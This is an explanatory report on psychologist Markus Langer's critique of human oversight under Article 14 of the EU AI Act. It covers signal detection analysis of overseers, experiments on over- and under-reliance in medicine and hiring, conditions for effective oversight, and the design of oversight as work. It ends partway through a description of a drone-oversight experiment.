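# Markus Langer on human oversight in the EU AI Act: a psychologist's assessment of Article 14

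## What Article 14 requires and what Langer says it lacks

Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce its risks. The European Union made it a legal duty with the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places most of its requirements on "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 contains the core of that duty. Markus Langer, a psychologist at the University of Freiburg, accepts human oversight in principle but objects that Article 14 assumes a person monitoring an AI system will catch its mistakes. He argues that only empirical research can check this assumption.

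Langer has held Freiburg's chair of work and organizational psychology since February 2024, after more than seven years at Saarland University and short posts in Marburg and Göttingen, according to the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Dr. Markus Langer*. Langer's doctoral research dealt with personnel selection and new technology in personnel management. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Markus Langer*, Langer told Barbara Steffen that the interest in AI went back to an earlier master's thesis on AI in hiring, and to the questions of how people react when AI takes part in a high-stakes decision and how they use its output in their own decisions. These questions are closely related to oversight, since a recruiter who checks a machine's ranking of applicants is overseeing the machine. Much of Langer's work since then has been with computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers, and some of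 it appears in their journals. One 2026 paper in a law journal addresses the Act's definition of an AI system.

### Who has to do what

High-risk AI systems are those whose uses the Act regulates most strictly, and two annexes define these uses. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The entries within each area are specific. For instance, software that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that detects financial fraud is not. Annex I covers AI in products that EU product law already regulates.

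The duties fall on two parties, the provider and the deployer, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, which excludes people who use AI privately. So a company that sells software for ranking job applications is a provider, and a firm that screens its applicants with the software is a deployer. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to human oversight, in this case the recruiter who is told to check the rankings.

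### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but not human oversight or effectiveness. Sarah Sterz, Langer and five colleagues observed in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that many authors had also discussed effective oversight without sufficiently addressing when oversight is effective.

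Paragraph 2 comes closest to defining effective oversight because it states the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. On a workable reading of the two provisions together, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe than it would be without the overseer. Symbolic oversight exists on paper or in appearance but does not reduce the likelihood or severity of harm.

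The same paragraph extends the aim to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses the provider did not intend but could expect, given how people behave. It also gives special weight to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk AI systems. The overseer is therefore left to deal with the problems that engineering and documentation did not solve, which are likely to be difficult.

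Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Providers can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider has to identify the measures in either case, so the seller of the ranking software must work out in advance what a recruiter at another company will need.

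Paragraph 4 is the part with the most psychology in it. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able

- (a) to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a machine's output. The Act uses the term for over-reliance, which is accepting outputs that the overseer should have rejected;
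- (c) to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene in its operation, or to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities. The system must also only enable people to do these things, which is a weaker requirement than ensuring that they do them. If the ranking software lets a recruiter restore a rejected applicant, it largely satisfies (d), even if the recruiter never restores anyone or always restores the wrong people.

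Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 sets a number of overseers. Under a wide exception, the rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

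Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The central one, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to choose overseers who are competent, trained and authorised to do the job, and to give them the support they need. The next paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's measures. The firm therefore largely decides how many rankings a recruiter checks in an hour and whether a colleague is available to discuss a doubtful one.

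### When the duties start

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* both give 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers. Many older sources give August 2026, which was correct for Annex III at the time.

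The change came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, political agreement was reached in May 2026, Parliament and Council voted in June, and the Omnibus was published on 24 July. One reason for the delay was that the harmonised European standards, the technical documents meant to explain how to comply, were late. The Omnibus did not change the core obligations, and the Commission's consolidated text shows no amendment to Article 14.

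It did loosen a related duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26 still requires overseers to have the "necessary" training.

### The charge of empirical naivety

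Langer states his thesis most bluntly in *Human oversight of AI*, an article written with Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Johann Laux of the University of Oxford. They write that regulations such as the AI Act mandate human oversight in a way that is "at best, empirically naïve". The article is part of the August 2026 special issue on artificial intelligence of In-Mind, a magazine in which psychologists explain research to the public.

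They attribute this to the dominance of computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists in debates on AI governance, where experts in human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems) are "rarely integral". As a result, they argue, the law treats human oversight almost exclusively as a way to reduce risk, although the evidence that it does so is limited. The law also overlooks other things a human might contribute, such as making a decision easier to understand or contest. They think involving human-factors experts earlier would have produced clearer guidance on what oversight should achieve and how to make it effective.

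Article 14(4)(b) is awkward for this view because it names automation bias in a binding provision, and few statutes name a psychological bias outright. In the interview with Steffen, when the Act was still a proposal, Langer credited the Union with consulting experts on issues like automation bias and working their insights into its regulations. The In-Mind article also concedes that the Act mentions over-reliance. "Rarely integral" is therefore defensible, but "absent" would not be, since the drafters had been told about automation bias.

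Much of the criticism still holds. Point (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not address the empirical question of whether awareness helps them resist it. It also covers only over-reliance. Overseers can also rely too little on a system and reject outputs they should have accepted, which Article 14 does not mention. Point (d) requires that overseers be able to override outputs, but does not acknowledge that overriding can do harm. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure whether overseers catch faulty outputs. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the AI system, but not the people overseeing it.

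A lawyer might answer that one article has to cover both credit scoring and border control, and that details of this kind belong in standards and guidance. That is a fair defence of the drafting, but it leaves the problem to standards whose delay helped to postpone the rules.

The complaint that the Act is too preoccupied with risk seems weaker. Sterz, Langer and their colleagues based *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* on the claim that risk mitigation is the main objective of human oversight, which is more or less what Article 14(2) provides. Legislators have to choose whether the law should also use overseers to make decisions more transparent, but researchers can test whether overseers reduce harm, so the word "empirically" is meaningful there.

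Langer, Baum and Laux write that amending Article 14 "may be unrealistic", so they turn to practice. The first step would be to settle what the overseer is for in a given setting, and to treat oversight as one layer of risk management among several, since no overseer can be the last defence against every remaining risk. The next step would be to design the conditions for oversight, namely the AI system itself, the overseer's training and the working environment.

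### Making the case in public

Before the article appeared, Langer organised a seminar on human oversight with Raimund Dachselt, Q. Vera Liao, Tim Miller and Nava Tintarev. It brought 29 researchers to Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in the Saarland, from 29 June to 4 July 2025. They came from 11 countries and worked in computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. Their stated aim was to establish "a science of human oversight", and the main product was a general framework for designing human oversight. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues published the proceedings as *Challenges of Human Oversight* in *Dagstuhl Reports, Volume 15, Issue 6* (2026).

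In the seminar's legal talk, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a law professor in Dresden and a co-author of Langer's, pointed out that human involvement can take many forms, including approval of each output, spot checks, and review after an affected person complains. Articles 14 and 26 cover only some of these forms and contain few specifications for technical design. She also noted that the oversight duties do not apply to AI systems meant only for a "preparatory task". This exception could matter a good deal, and it is unclear how to read the phrase. A working group on hiring, which included Langer, had trouble with the stop button. A "safe state" is easy enough to picture for a moving machine, but the group listed its meaning for software that matches applicants with jobs as an open challenge.

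Another group that included Langer described the psychological side of the subject as "old human factors wine in a new bottle". The phrase implies that much of the relevant research was already available to the drafters, which strengthens the case against them. The participants also spent a session inventing plots for the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. In one, a border agent named Otto sees his job shrink to a formality as AI takes over, despite new oversight rules meant to keep humans responsible.

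On 9 July 2025 Schloss Dagstuhl issued a press release, *Lässt sich KI beaufsichtigen?*, which named Langer as the contact for scientific questions. According to the English version, *Oversight of AI, can it work?*, the seminar's key questions included where the AI Act falls short. Its main example is a doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system. The doctor makes the final decision, so there appears to be oversight, but its effectiveness depends on whether the doctor is willing and able to examine the AI's result and take on the extra work of correcting it. The participants agreed that effective oversight is possible, "but by no means trivial". The release also concluded that, because human oversight serves as a safety net, AI systems with considerable residual risks will come onto the European market.

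Langer has since taken the argument to German policymakers. He is one of ten editors, alongside Laux and Lauber-Rönsberg, of *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the third series of Policy Ultra-Briefs. The German Psychological Society's *Call for Policy Ultra Briefs Psychologie und Demokratie* (2025) describes these as papers of about 7,000 characters that turn psychological research into recommendations for politicians, officials and the media. The editors start from the view that the AI Act leaves policymakers to put abstract rules on human-centredness, transparency and AI literacy into practice, and that they need psychological knowledge to do it. The nine contributions include one on whether AI that grades exams is really a high risk and another on how far transparency duties for chatbots help users.

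## Why overseers miss errors and overrule correct outputs

Measures that reduce over-reliance often increase under-reliance, where overseers reject outputs they should have accepted. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) therefore proposed analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. They start from the claim that oversight is effective only if overseers reliably detect errors, and count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

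### Sensitivity and response criterion

In oversight, the signal is a fault in the AI's output. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags. Faulty outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but some faulty outputs look fine and some correct ones look odd. The response criterion is the level of suspicion at which the overseer chooses to flag an output. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell faulty outputs from correct ones, regardless of the criterion.

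Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into standard-normal units, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. A d' of 0 means the overseer flags faulty and correct outputs equally often. A positive c means the overseer needs a lot of evidence before flagging an output, and a negative c means little evidence is enough.

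The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference between sensitivity and response bias with a memory test. One person recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier and mistakes 16% of the new faces for old ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also mistakes half of the new ones. The first person gets 84% of the answers right and the second 74%, yet their sensitivity, measured as d', is about 2 in both cases. The second person just says "old" on weaker evidence. An overseer like that would catch nearly every faulty output but reject half of the correct ones, and an employer who counted only the catches would rate that overseer highly.

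Langer and colleagues argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and the criterion. Incentives mostly affect the criterion. A recruiter who must justify every override in writing has a reason to override less, and one who is blamed for every bad recommendation has a reason to override more, but neither becomes better at spotting a bad ranking. Extra time can raise sensitivity if there is more evidence to examine, such as an applicant's full file. Time pressure can also shift the criterion.

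The effects of training and explanations are harder to predict. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, most of them with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Sensitivity rose in every group between a practice phase with feedback and the test phase, and did not differ significantly between groups. People who received recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people without AI, and this shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. Prior knowledge predicted higher sensitivity but did not prevent the shift. Participants were looking for themes in word puzzles, not faults in an AI's output, so the size of the effect may not carry over to oversight. The experiment shows that a design can change the kind of errors people make without changing their overall accuracy.

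### How a competent doctor can make a better system worse

In their In-Mind article, Langer, Baum and Laux imagine an AI tool called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, while human doctors diagnose 80% correctly. They ask how often the doctors can tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones, but don't answer. The following calculation, which is not in their article, assumes 1,000 cases with two possible diagnoses each, and that the doctor's errors are independent of DocBot's.

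DocBot gets 100 of the 1,000 cases wrong. A doctor who overrules it at every disagreement corrects 80 of these errors, so H is 0.80, and leaves 20. But the doctor is also wrong in 20% of the 900 cases that DocBot got right, so F is 0.20 and the doctor replaces 180 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. The total is 200 errors, twice as many as without the doctor, because the doctor's own diagnoses have replaced DocBot's and are less accurate.

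The doctor's d' is 1.68. With the same sensitivity, the doctor could do better by overruling only when very sure:

| Doctor's policy | H | F | Faults missed | Correct outputs overruled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrule | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrule at every disagreement | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Stricter criterion | 0.52 | 0.05 | 48 | 45 | 93 |
| Best possible criterion | 0.32 | 0.016 | 68 | 14 | 82 |

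The doctor who makes the fewest errors therefore lets two thirds of DocBot's faults through. This is the right policy for someone with this sensitivity, although it looks like over-reliance if one counts only the missed faults.

The margin shrinks quickly as the AI improves. A doctor who catches 80% of the faults breaks even with DocBot at a false alarm rate of 8.9%. If DocBot were 99% accurate, the break-even rate would be 0.8%, and even the best possible criterion would prevent only about one error in 8,000 cases.

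The first of two important assumptions is that all errors are equally harmful. If missing a fault does more than 2.25 times as much harm as wrongly overruling a correct output, overruling DocBot at every disagreement is better than never overruling it. At nearly five times the harm, it is also better than the stricter criterion in the table. The harms could differ this much if DocBot typically erred by overlooking a tumour and the doctor by ordering an unnecessary scan. A legislator who worries about rare catastrophic outputs could reasonably accept many needless overrulings.

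The second assumption, that the doctor and DocBot make errors independently, is probably too optimistic, because a scan that confuses one is likely to confuse the other. If the doctor is still right in 80% of all cases but in only half of those that DocBot gets wrong, d' falls to 0.97, and the best possible criterion prevents about one error per 1,000 cases instead of 18. Doctors seem to overlook this dependence. In an experiment reported in the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, professional radiologists treated their own information and the AI's predictions as statistically independent.

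### Under-reliance when the AI works, over-reliance when it fails

Experimental results are mostly consistent with the arithmetic. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone and a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey on highly reliable decision support. When an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together usually do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Researchers have seen this in radiology, baggage screening, face matching and the detection of fake reviews. The article suggests that people underestimate the AI's accuracy, trust human judgment more than a machine's, and want to feel that they are contributing. The last motive is a problem for the AI Act, because people assigned to oversee a system may feel they aren't doing their job if they approve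 everything.

Several medical studies found that under-reliance was the bigger problem. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues had 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant saw every case three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with only a prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice hurt their diagnoses more than accepting incorrect advice did, and it was associated with high uncertainty. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially in difficult cases with bleeding. So explanations can help, perhaps more when they point to evidence the reader can check.

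*Calibrating Reliance* reports similar results from simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans and heart traces. Participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common and more consequential than following bad advice. One would expect this with a fairly accurate AI, because people have many more chances to reject a correct output than to accept a faulty one.

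Over-reliance becomes the main danger when a system breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), with Langer as last author, studied this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. In their experiment, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but its actual reliability fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, then 0%.

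The participants' accuracy fell with the AI's, from 81% to 58%. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so they accepted about 42% of the faulty outputs. Anyone who had realised this could have scored 100% by always choosing the opposite. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% reported noticing it when the researchers asked directly.

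Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation, a technique called cognitive forcing that is meant to keep people thinking independently. It did not help, and in the last block this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their unaided answers stayed about as accurate as before, so they were giving up correct judgments after seeing wrong advice. Their confidence in their own diagnoses also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

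A collapse to 0% within 40 recordings is an unusual malfunction. The last block also paired each sound with the wrong picture as an extra clue, so it is hard to say what caused the result there. Still, a subtler fault in a busy hospital would presumably be harder to notice.

Whether these participants were effective overseers depends on the standard used. Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible standards: a person with AI should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. Article 14 aims to reduce the risks of a system in use, which suggests the first. By that standard, the participants did harm in the first block, where they scored below the AI's 90%, and were effective in the other three, where they corrected some of its errors. But in those three blocks they also did worse than unaided participants, so patients would have been better off if the hospital had switched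 the AI off.

People do sometimes catch errors. The In-Mind article by Langer, Baum and Laux cites De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) as a promising example. It found that staff screening calls to a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow an algorithm's risk score when the score was wrong. A person who has information that the system lacks is much better placed to catch errors than the doctor in the DocBot example. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* supports this, since contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, while AI predictions did not always.

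The largest successful example is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial is good evidence that AI helps radiologists, but it cannot show whether the radiologists made the AI safer, because it had no group in which the AI read the scans alone.

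### Why unfair outputs are harder to detect

Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before outputs can be judged unfair. Until then, it is unclear which outputs are faulty, so overseers' hit rate can't be measured. Tumour detection is different because a later biopsy can usually confirm whether a tumour is present.

Their hiring example, retold in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), shows the difficulty. A provider declares its software fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test. But the overseer may conclude that the selection was fair, perhaps because the fourth man was clearly the better candidate. EU non-discrimination law does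 not settle the question with a number either, since courts have relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics.

Checking applications one at a time would not reveal the problem either, because each of the seven invitations may look reasonable. The pattern appears only in the totals, which are so small here that inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. To have the usual 80% probability of distinguishing a real gap between 30% and 40% from chance, an overseer would need roughly 350 applicants of each sex, which few recruiters will see for one job.

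People's readiness to call something unfair can also vary independently of their ability to detect unfairness. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) applied signal detection theory to corporate decisions and found that the extent of the harm had only a small effect on observers' sensitivity (how well they could tell unfair decisions from fair ones) but a large effect on their response criterion (how readily they called a decision unfair).

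The most direct test of oversight against discrimination is the European Commission's *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a Joint Research Centre study of about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from a discriminatory AI and some with advice from an AI designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, so some might have let a discriminatory recommendation stand even if they had recognised it.

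### Does awareness of automation bias help?

To address automation bias, the Act provides that overseers should be able to "remain aware" of it. Laux and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will have much effect as written.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that telling overseers about automation bias does not address its causes. Psychologists have linked the bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, interface design, training and accountability. Article 14 also places the duty on the provider, although the deployer controls the workload. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual.

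In the Act's favour, awareness can change behaviour. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which warnings made non-experts less likely to take on an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. But the AI in that task was biased, so more caution was the right response. A general warning does not identify which outputs are faulty, so it may loosen the criterion without improving sensitivity. If it led the strict doctor in the DocBot example to overrule at every disagreement, the hit rate would rise from 52% to 80%, but total errors would rise from 93 to 200.

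Laux and Ruschemeier call this danger overcorrection. In their charitable reading of the Act, legislators may have considered wrongly overruling a machine less worrying than wrongly obeying it, because overruling at least leaves the decision to a human. That value judgment is defensible, but it fits poorly with Article 14's aim of reducing risks, since a wrong overruling can harm a patient or job applicant just as much.

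They propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI. This would also cover under-reliance, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost.

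## What an overseer needs to be effective

A test may show that overseers miss faults, but an employer who wants to fix this also has to know what the overseers lacked. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Langer and their colleagues propose that an effective overseer needs four things, which together are also enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

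### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button. For software that assesses university applications, it may be enough if the overseer can disregard an assessment and report the problem to the provider. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does the option to object in a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".

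Epistemic access means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. This knowledge does not have to be complete, but it must be enough for the task.

Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. A severely sleep-deprived overseer lacks it. A badly designed job can also take it away from a healthy and conscientious person, for example when watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

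An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. The paper's counterexample is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer may have plenty of power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm.

Most philosophical accounts hold that people are morally responsible for something if they could influence it, knew enough about the situation and were in control of their own actions. These requirements match causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Sterz and colleagues conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible for reducing the risk and also have fitting intentions. Responsibility alone is not enough, because the racist overseer is fully responsible for the results but useless as a safeguard. The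 argument also implies that a firm cannot fairly blame its recruiter for a ranking the recruiter had no authority to change. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this moral claim as a legal definition of responsibility.

The four conditions are better at explaining why oversight failed than at predicting that it will work, because it is unclear what counts as "enough" knowledge. The doctor who oversees DocBot may be alert and well-meaning and have full authority to overrule it, yet still double the number of errors by overruling it at every disagreement. One could reconcile this with the definition by saying that the doctor did not know enough, but nobody could have established that without counting the errors. The authors say they left the definition vague intentionally, since different settings require different amounts of knowledge and power, and they don't specify how much is enough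 in any of them.

### What helps, and what Article 14 leaves out

Sterz and colleagues sort the factors that help or hinder overseers into three groups: the technical design of the system, the individual overseer and the working environment. The table lists some of these factors by the condition they affect, with the AI Act provisions that Sterz and colleagues match to each condition.

| Condition | Helped by | Hindered by | Covered in the AI Act by |
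|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ways to intervene, training, expertise | Time pressure | Article 14(4)(d) and (e), Article 26 |
| Epistemic access | Understandable system, training, expertise | Exhaustion, automation bias, time pressure | Article 14(4)(a) and (c), partly (b), Article 26 |
| Self-control | Training, conscientiousness, good job design | Exhaustion, automation bias | Article 14(4)(d) and (e), partly (b) |
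| Fitting intentions | Training, motivation, good job design | Exhaustion, conflicting roles | Almost nothing |

Conflicting roles are easy to overlook. A recruiter may have to find the best candidates and prevent unfair rankings. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper, the recruiter cannot fully do both.

Many of these links are plausible hypotheses, and the authors say some still need considerable empirical research. For example, they suggest that overseers may judge an output better if they form their own view before seeing it, but this did not help in the experiment with heart recordings described earlier.

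The main gap in the Act concerns overseers' intentions. According to Sterz and colleagues, the law regulates what people do rather than what they want, although its penalties give a strong incentive to comply. But these penalties fall on organisations such as providers and deployers, so they motivate an individual overseer only if the employer passes the incentive on, for instance by allowing time for careful checks.

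The authors also point out that Article 14(4) requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but does not mention its input. This omission could matter a good deal in hiring. If software scores recorded interviews from a transcript, a bad microphone can garble the transcript and lower the score. The score may still look normal, so the overseer would find the fault only by checking the recording or transcript.

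Technical standards may fill some of these gaps, but a provider that follows them is only presumed to have complied with the law. If a dispute reaches court, judges will still have to decide whether people could oversee the system "effectively". Sterz and colleagues offer their definition partly to help judges make that decision.

### Spreading oversight across an organisation

Even an overseer who meets all four conditions sees only some of a system's outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the framework from the Dagstuhl seminar, therefore describes oversight as work for several people with different jobs.

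They too define human oversight as an assigned task, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not an overseer. They add that an organisation has to train people for it, and that overseers should intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it. The aim is to reduce risks sufficiently, and oversight is again effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This definition is based on results, whereas the 2024 definition describes the overseer. The two are compatible if oversight is judged by whether it reduces harm, and the four conditions help to explain why it does or doesn't.

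The least demanding form of effective oversight is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the overseer to recognise faulty outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding form is synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Most of the experiments described earlier did not achieve synergy.

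The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs before they do harm, systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual obligations. In every layer, overseers follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and then monitor the effects. They can pass problems they cannot solve to another layer.

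The paper's most detailed example is an AI tool that helps radiologists find bleeding in head scans. The authors expect certain features to confuse the tool, including harmless calcifications, which it might start mistaking for blood.

In the real-time layer, a radiologist sees that the tool has flagged a scan and highlighted a region. The radiologist compares this with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans, and considers what would happen if the flag were wrong. The radiologist then decides that the flag is wrong, corrects the report and records the discrepancy. The radiologist is both a user of the tool and its overseer, because the framework defines roles and one person can hold more than one.

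In the systemic layer, senior radiologists and clinical safety staff review logs and performance figures every week or month. A cluster of similar corrections after a software update would suggest that the tool has a recurring fault. The reviewers could then limit the tool to certain groups of patients, have it retrained, or suspend it and inform the provider.

In the compliance layer, compliance officers and regulators receive audit findings and reports of harm. They check whether the tool still meets its approval requirements. If it does not, they can order retraining, restrict its use or withdraw the approval.

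Few participants in the heart-recording experiment noticed that the AI had become unreliable, and unfair hiring often shows only in the totals. Someone working at the systemic layer, who sees hundreds of cases together, has a better chance of noticing either problem. But this layer depends partly on the radiologists' corrections. If the radiologists accept the false flags, there will be no cluster of corrections to find, although a jump in the number of flags might still reveal the fault.

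Monitoring and intervention can fail for different reasons. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task with three preconditions: the relevant information must be available, and overseers must notice it and interpret it correctly. A radiologist may never see a confidence score that takes five clicks to open, or may see a badly calibrated score and trust it too much. Intervention has two preconditions. The overseer must be able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so, and the intervention must be feasible. A hospital, for example, may be unable to switch off a tool that its emergency department depends on.

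The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology. Filling it in for hiring revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore prompt useful questions, but the researchers did not test whether it reduces harm.

People are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because their vigilance fades. Using AI may also erode overseers' expertise, since a radiologist who relies on it gets less practice at reading scans unaided. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial automation in 1983. Training can counteract this loss of skill, but a hospital would then have to pay to maintain skills that the AI was supposed to make less necessary.

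The behaviour of systems made up of many interacting AI agents can be hard to interpret, and overseeing them in real time may be infeasible. Gaube and colleagues suggest that such systems may also need guardrails that people set before deployment. People would then exercise much of their judgment before anything has gone wrong, when it is harder to know what to look for.

### When the job is badly designed

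Cedric Faas, a computer scientist at Saarland University, has led several studies with Langer on what oversight is like as work. One of them, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), used workshops with four groups of three people from computer science and psychology, all with grading experience. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

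Most participants began by regrading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later called this inefficient, and participants reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One said the layout of the answers had brought back "old habits of grading exams". On reflection, they preferred to check selected answers, such as those with full marks or none, or those of students just below the pass mark. One participant, who had set out to save students from failing because of an AI error, had a better experience than the rest of the group.

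The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution and contact with colleagues. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer so that they would not be tempted to regrade everything. Some wanted a human-like AI colleague, which Faas et al. warn could encourage over-reliance.

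Regrading gives the overseer an independent judgment, which can reveal a fault that a quick glance would miss. But it uses up the time that the AI was meant to save, and nobody can do it carefully in 15 seconds. The study did not count how many grading errors the participants caught, so it cannot show which strategy would protect students best. Checking only borderline students, for example, would leave other students' wrong marks uncorrected.

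Faas and colleagues interpreted the results using SMART, a model of work design. In this model, good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They link these qualities to the four conditions, saying that stimulating work helps overseers keep their attention on the task and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

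An interface can also affect how responsible overseers feel. For *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone in an online experiment. The drone got into difficulty ten times, and each time participants had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen showed six actions, and a simulated AI let participants choose from all six, four, two or only one of them. They could also reject all the actions, but rarely did. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds, but in the last round every action led to a crash.

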